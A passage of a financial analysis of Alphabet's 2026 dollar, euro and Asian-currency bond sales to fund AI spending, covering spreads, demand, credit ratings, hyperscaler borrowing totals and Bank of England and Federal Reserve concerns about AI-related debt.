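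Some of the 35 basis points was a new-issue concession, so the spread on Alphabet's existing bonds had probably widened by less than that. Dina (2026), in *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up*, reported that Alphabet offered higher yields than some of its existing bonds paid, but did not say how much higher.

The August terms also give a rough value for February's 40-year bond, for which no price from that week is available. If investors could get 6.50% on a new bond, they would have paid about $89 for one with a coupon of 5.75%. Allowing for a concession of 10 basis points raises the estimate to about $91. Buyers of the 40-year dollar bond had therefore lost about as much as buyers of the 100-year sterling bond. The sterling bond attracted far more attention, but its extra 60 years added little to the loss.

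Investors placed about $115 billion of orders at the peak, or $4.60 for every dollar of bonds, compared with a little over $5 in February. They placed more orders in August partly because the bonds paid more, so the larger order book is not evidence of greater trust in Alphabet. Dina ranked it behind only Oracle's and Amazon's largest order books of the year, and took it as a sign that the market had recovered from a sell-off in July, which Alphabet's higher spending forecast had helped cause. That is partly right, since Alphabet raised a very large sum within weeks of the sell-off.

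The amount by which banks cut the spread during a sale is also a poor guide to demand. In August they started at 155 basis points on the 40-year bond and finished at 130. That cut of 25 basis points was the same as in February, although Alphabet ended up paying over a third more in spread.

Demand for long bonds held up. Bonds of 20 years or more made up 40% of the August sale, compared with 36% of February's, and their coupons rose by no more than those on three- and five-year bonds. If lenders had begun to doubt that Alphabet would survive into the 2060s, coupons on the longest bonds would probably have risen much more than those on the short ones. This is only rough evidence, because Treasury yields may have risen by different amounts at different maturities.

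Alphabet told investors through its banks that it now planned to sell dollar bonds twice a year. A timetable can reassure lenders, who otherwise have to guess when the next huge sale will come. But it also gives them a reason to hold out for higher yields, because they know Alphabet plans to sell more bonds in about six months.

In August, Alphabet accepted a wider spread and higher rates than in February, although it had $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. A company that borrows only when terms are good would have waited, so the August sale fits Ashworth's account less well than February's did. The decision still looks reasonable in hindsight, because Alphabet's borrowing costs had risen again by November.

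### After the October results

Alphabet's third-quarter results on 28 October disappointed investors. Revenue grew 25% to $127.6 billion, below the $128.0 billion analysts had expected, and earnings also fell short, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* that Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value the next day, its largest one-day fall ever, and that its shares fell almost 19% over October.

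The following Monday, 2 November, Alphabet began selling €6 billion of bonds in seven tranches, with maturities of two to 19 years. Orders passed €17 billion, or about €2.80 for every euro on sale. GlobalCapital's average for senior euro bonds was €3.50, so demand was somewhat below normal, although the two figures may come from different stages of a sale. Still, few companies could raise €6 billion in the week after such a fall in their shares. Lenders were less eager than in February, but Alphabet was not close to losing access to the market.

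On the same Monday, Alphabet's February bond due in 2031 traded at $95.43, and Kitson described it as stable. At that price it yields about 5.3%, which is 1.2 percentage points more than in February and 0.4 points more than the coupon on August's five-year bond. That yield is the best available guide to what Alphabet would have paid in early November to borrow dollars for four or five years. On a $3 billion bond, the increase since February would add $36 million a year in interest.

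Most of that increase probably came from Treasuries. If Treasury yields had not moved, the spread on the bond would have widened from 43 basis points to about 160, more than the spread Alphabet paid in August on 40-year debt. Lenders rarely charge a company a wider spread on a short loan than on a long one unless they fear it will soon default, and nothing in Alphabet's accounts suggests a default is likely soon.

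Holders of the 2031 bond have lost little. The price is down about 4.5% since the sale, but interest has made up nearly 3 percentage points of that, and Alphabet will repay the full face value in a little over four years. Shareholders lost far more in October alone. This is what one would expect if investors doubted that AI spending would make Alphabet richer but still trusted it to pay its debts.

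On 12 November Alphabet priced its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. The yields ranged from 2.5% to 5.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). The Hong Kong dollar bonds yielded 4.35% for two years, 4.70% for five and 5.20% for ten. The five-year yield is lower than the 5.3% on the 2031 US dollar bond, but as with the Swiss bonds, most of the apparent saving would disappear if Alphabet swapped the money into US dollars.

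### What the rating agencies have done

Neither Moody's nor S&P appears to have changed Alphabet's rating or outlook since February. In August, S&P said that Alphabet and Microsoft were still far from the level at which it would downgrade them, according to Radiocor's *AI*, an Italian news agency report. S&P cited their varied businesses and strong operating cash flow, but noted that Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative.

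In the same review, S&P cut Oracle to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, because AI infrastructure was riskier than Oracle's traditional software business. At the end of October, S&P changed the outlook on Meta's AA− rating from stable to negative, citing the pressure AI spending was putting on Meta's balance sheet, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). A negative outlook means a downgrade has become more likely.

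The agencies' calm is compatible with the wider spreads because a rating covers only the risk of default. If lenders wanted the extra 35 basis points on Alphabet's 40-year bond purely because they feared default, and expected to recover 40% of their money in a default, they would have to expect nearly six more defaults a year among every thousand such companies. The average for AA-rated companies since 1981 is 0.2 per thousand a year.

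It is much more likely that lenders wanted most of the extra yield because Alphabet keeps selling bonds and they already own a lot of them. That supports a narrower version of the sceptics' warning. Lenders in February may have been right about Alphabet's ability to repay but charged too little because they underestimated how much more it would borrow.

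## Whether borrowing on this scale strains the bond market

Alphabet is one of several companies borrowing heavily for AI, and even lenders who trust each company may end up holding more of these bonds than they want. So far this has mainly raised borrowing costs for the AI companies themselves. The wider market for highly rated corporate bonds was calm in November, but many of the riskier loans for AI were made outside that market.

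### How much the companies have borrowed

The asset manager Vanguard counted the bonds sold by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, in figures published in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*.

| Year | Bonds sold | Share of new US investment-grade bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 billion | 4% |
| 2021 | $41.7 billion | 4% |
| 2022 | $47.9 billion | 6% |
| 2023 | $17.2 billion | 2% |
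| 2024 | $20.1 billion | 2% |
| 2025 | $93.3 billion | 6% |
| 2026, to the end of July | $132 billion | 11% |

The five companies sold an average of about $35 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, and nearly four times that in the first seven months of 2026. Other counts are higher. Bank of America put the companies' US sales in 2025 at $121 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. Dina gave about $194 billion for the first seven months of 2026, which is $62 billion more than Vanguard's figure, probably because Vanguard leaves out bonds in foreign currencies.

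In February, Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers to borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025, Bloomberg reported. That now looks much too high. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists about $99 billion of bonds from Amazon, $80 billion from Alphabet, $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle, and none from Microsoft, a total of $229 billion. Brill, a corporate bond manager at the investment firm Invesco, published these figures on 30 November, but the Alphabet figure seems to stop in September. Alphabet's November sales bring the total to about $244 billion. The Bank of England expects the year's figure to pass $305 billion, which would still be well short of Morgan Stanley's forecast.

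The companies borrowed less even though their expected spending rose. In January, Moody's expected six hyperscalers to spend $500 billion in 2026. By the end of July, analysts expected five hyperscalers alone to spend $777 billion. More of the money must therefore have come from other sources, such as the companies' own cash, new shares, and deals in which a separate company does the borrowing.

Wider counts include some of those deals.

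| What the count covers | Period | Amount | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds from hyperscalers and data-centre developers | 2026, to late October | almost $368 billion | less than a sixth of that a year earlier |
| AI-related debt of all kinds, including loans | 2026, to late November | $599 billion | $226 billion in all of 2025 |
| Debt for advanced computing, without some private deals | 2026, to October | more than $680 billion | $130 billion in all of 2023 |

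The top row comes from a report by the Chinese news site 金融界, *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026), which also ranked Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer. The row's comparison exaggerates the growth, because Alphabet and Amazon made large sales in November 2025, just after the earlier period ended. The $599 billion comes from another 金融界 report, *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), and the $680 billion from the US Federal Reserve. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), these two totals use different definitions, so the $599 billion is not simply a part of the $680 billion.

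Estimates of AI's share of new bonds vary for similar reasons. The Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers sold about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds issued in 2026. The Federal Reserve's figure is about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023, but it covers a wider group of technology borrowers and excludes banks and other financial companies from the total.

### How the borrowing could affect other companies

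Most funds limit how much they lend to any one company. If a fund's limit is 3% of its money and it already has 2.9% in Alphabet's bonds, it can buy very little of the company's next bond issue, even if its managers trust Alphabet. The banks selling the bonds must then find other buyers, who may want a higher yield.

The higher yield can raise borrowing costs for companies that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose Alphabet and a drugmaker both pay a spread of 60 basis points, and Alphabet has to raise its spread to 80 to sell a large new bond. Some investors will sell the drugmaker's bonds to buy Alphabet's. The price of the drugmaker's bonds falls, their yield rises, and the drugmaker pays more the next time it borrows, although its business hasn't changed.

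Index funds add to this pressure because a bond index usually gives the most weight to the companies with the most debt. Unlike in a share index, a company can increase its weight just by borrowing, without investors valuing it more highly. Brill's figures include $158 billion of dollar bonds from the hyperscalers. Those would make up about 2% of a market of roughly $8 trillion, so a $10 billion fund that copies the market would need nearly $200 million of them. Unless its clients put in new money, the fund has to sell a little of everything else to buy them.

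The hyperscalers do not yet dominate the market for investment-grade dollar bonds. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expected the debt of the seven largest AI companies to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Even if all of that debt were in such bonds, which it isn't, it would be about a tenth of the market.

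Downgrades could make index funds sell bonds quickly. S&P now rates Oracle BBB−, so one more cut would lower it to junk, and funds that copy an investment-grade index sell bonds that leave the index. Oracle sold $43 billion of bonds in its September 2025 and February 2026 sales alone. But index providers commonly use the middle rating of three agencies, so a cut by S&P might not be enough to remove Oracle's bonds. Meta is in much less danger, despite the negative outlook S&P gave it in October, because its AA− rating is six steps above Oracle's.

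### What has happened to spreads

Spreads have not widened for most companies, as would be expected if AI borrowing were straining the whole market. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the Federal Reserve found in November that investment-grade spreads had changed little since its previous report and that junk-bond spreads had risen slightly. Both spreads were below their long-run medians. At the end of November, Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s in basis points and saw no effect from AI borrowing on the broader market.

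The market also absorbed far more bonds than forecasters had expected. US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, about 30% more than a year earlier. Barclays had forecast growth of 11.8% for the year. By Brill's figures, the hyperscalers accounted for at most a little over a third of the increase, even if they sold no bonds in the same months of 2025. Borrowing for takeovers also added to the increase.

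This calm partly depends on high interest rates. Brill reported that investment-grade yields had been lower about 80% of the time over the previous ten years. Many investors buy for the total yield and care less about the spread. If government yields fell, those investors might want wider spreads to keep buying.

The evidence of strain is clearer in the AI companies' own bonds. Their spreads widened and orders for them dropped in July, when Dina also reported a lukewarm response to a bond for one of Meta's data centres. Large orders returned in August, but Alphabet paid a wider spread, and demand for its euro bonds in November was somewhat below normal.

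Lenders have also become stricter about the terms of data-centre deals. According to Brill, they want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and they prefer completed buildings to construction sites. In December, the bond deal linked to Alphabet met weak demand. So lenders are charging more for AI risk, or refusing it, without charging other borrowers more.

That could change if the borrowing continues to grow. Invesco may own bonds issued by these companies, which would give Brill a reason to sound reassuring. But he is holding back cash because he expects the bonds to get cheaper. If many investors do the same, they weaken demand now, but their later purchases may limit how far prices fall.

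Spreads also can't show whether AI borrowing has raised interest rates for everyone, because they stay the same if company and government yields rise together. The Bank of England thought AI investment might be pushing up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates by increasing demand for capital. That would make borrowing more expensive for governments and households too. Higher gilt yields caused some of the fall in the price of Alphabet's 100-year bond, so AI borrowing may have contributed indirectly to that fall.

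The Bank gave no estimate of this effect, and it attributed the recent rise in British government yields mainly to energy prices and resilient growth. But some effect is plausible because the amounts are so large. According to the Bank, hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-centre operators together will borrow more in 2026 than the British government.

### What the central banks fear

The Bank of England's concern has moved from a fall in share prices to the connections between lenders, AI companies and their suppliers. In December 2025, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. That outside funding would be around $500 billion a year, an amount AI-related debt in 2026 has already passed. The Bank feared that a sharp fall in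 the prices of AI shares and other assets would also cause losses on loans.

In July 2026 the Bank of England found that weaknesses in credit markets had persisted and in some cases worsened, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was now worried that trouble in one part of the financial system would spread to others.

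Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report, described how a fall in AI shares could spread to the bond market. If investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, AI shares would fall, and hedge funds that had bought shares with borrowed money would have to raise cash by selling other assets, including government bonds. Yields would then rise for borrowers with no connection to AI, just as the AI companies found it harder to pay for what they had promised to buy.

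The market had a mild version of this test in November, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week before prices partly recovered. The Bank found that some hedge funds had made the swings larger by cutting their borrowing, but that there was little effect on other markets. This is reassuring about a short fall in share prices, but weaker evidence about a long decline in AI revenue, which would damage the borrowers themselves.

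The Federal Reserve examined the financing of data centres in detail for the first time in its November report. It compared the boom with the telecoms investment of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and expected AI investment to outpace it soon. Until 2026, strong cash flow had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow for AI investment. In September and October the Federal Reserve asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system. About 87% named AI, up from 50% in the spring survey. The sample is small, and people often worry most about whatever is in the news, but that is a large change in a few months.

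One arrangement that concerned the Federal Reserve is circular financing, in which a supplier helps its customer to pay. Suppose an AI start-up borrows $1 billion to buy chips, and the lender can seize the chips if the start-up fails. The chipmaker promises the lender that the chips will still be worth $400 million in three years, and also owns shares in the start-up. If demand for AI collapses and the chips are worth only $100 million, the chipmaker may owe the lender $300 million. Its shares in the start-up could also be worthless, and its sales to other customers would be falling.

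### Whether large earnings make the debt safe

Supporters of the borrowing reply that the largest companies owe little compared with what they earn. Brill calculated that the hyperscalers' debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) had grown by $323 billion. The companies could in principle repay the new debt with about 14 months of the extra earnings.

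This is a good reason not to expect Alphabet or Amazon to default soon. But EBITDA, like interest cover, leaves out capital expenditure. Brill expected their combined free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. To cover the 2027 shortfall with bonds, they would have to sell nearly as much as they have sold so far in 2026.

The recovery depends on forecasts that EBITDA will grow quickly and capital expenditure will level off. Brill cited a projection that EBITDA would grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it. If it grew 15% a year instead, EBITDA in 2029 would be about 30% lower than projected. Analysts expect the five companies' capital expenditure to be $1.08 trillion in 2027 and a little under $1.2 trillion in each of the following three years, but spending forecasts for 2026 turned out far too low.

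The companies' debt is also much smaller than their other commitments. Lichtenberg reported that the seven companies the Federal Reserve examined had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started, and had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that oblige them to pay. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' combined debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion. Its list of hyperscalers includes SpaceX, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

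Like Alphabet's own commitments, these totals are not forecasts of losses. The Federal Reserve also didn't discount the payments to their present value, though many are due years from now, so its figures can't be compared directly with debt.

Still, the promises let weaker companies borrow on the basis of a hyperscaler's credit standing. For example, a developer with a poor credit rating might agree to lease a data centre it has yet to build to a hyperscaler. Lenders advance the developer $1 billion because they expect the hyperscaler to pay the rent. The hyperscaler reports no debt when it signs. If the lease runs for 10 years and the loan for 20, the lenders also depend on the hyperscaler renewing or another tenant wanting the building, so the loan could fail even if the hyperscaler keeps every promise it made.

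High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds, which lend without selling bonds to the public, hold the riskier parts of this debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies. Much of that is probably safe, since it includes loans to some of the world's most profitable companies. Barr worried that investors might sell everything in a panic because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

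The claim that the danger lies less in Alphabet than in many companies borrowing at once is therefore only partly right. Alphabet's debt is modest for its earnings, but its purchase commitments, future leases and guarantees came to about $1.15 trillion at the end of September. Adding its debt brings the total to roughly a third of the Bank of England's $4 trillion figure, although the two may not count exactly the same things. If Alphabet cut its spending sharply to protect its bondholders, its suppliers and landlords would lose business, and some of their lenders might not be repaid.

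Some investors, such as life insurers that bought Alphabet's 100-year bond to match the pensions they owe, may also have lent to data-centre developers. If demand for AI fell, a developer might default, and the Alphabet bond would probably lose value at about the same time.
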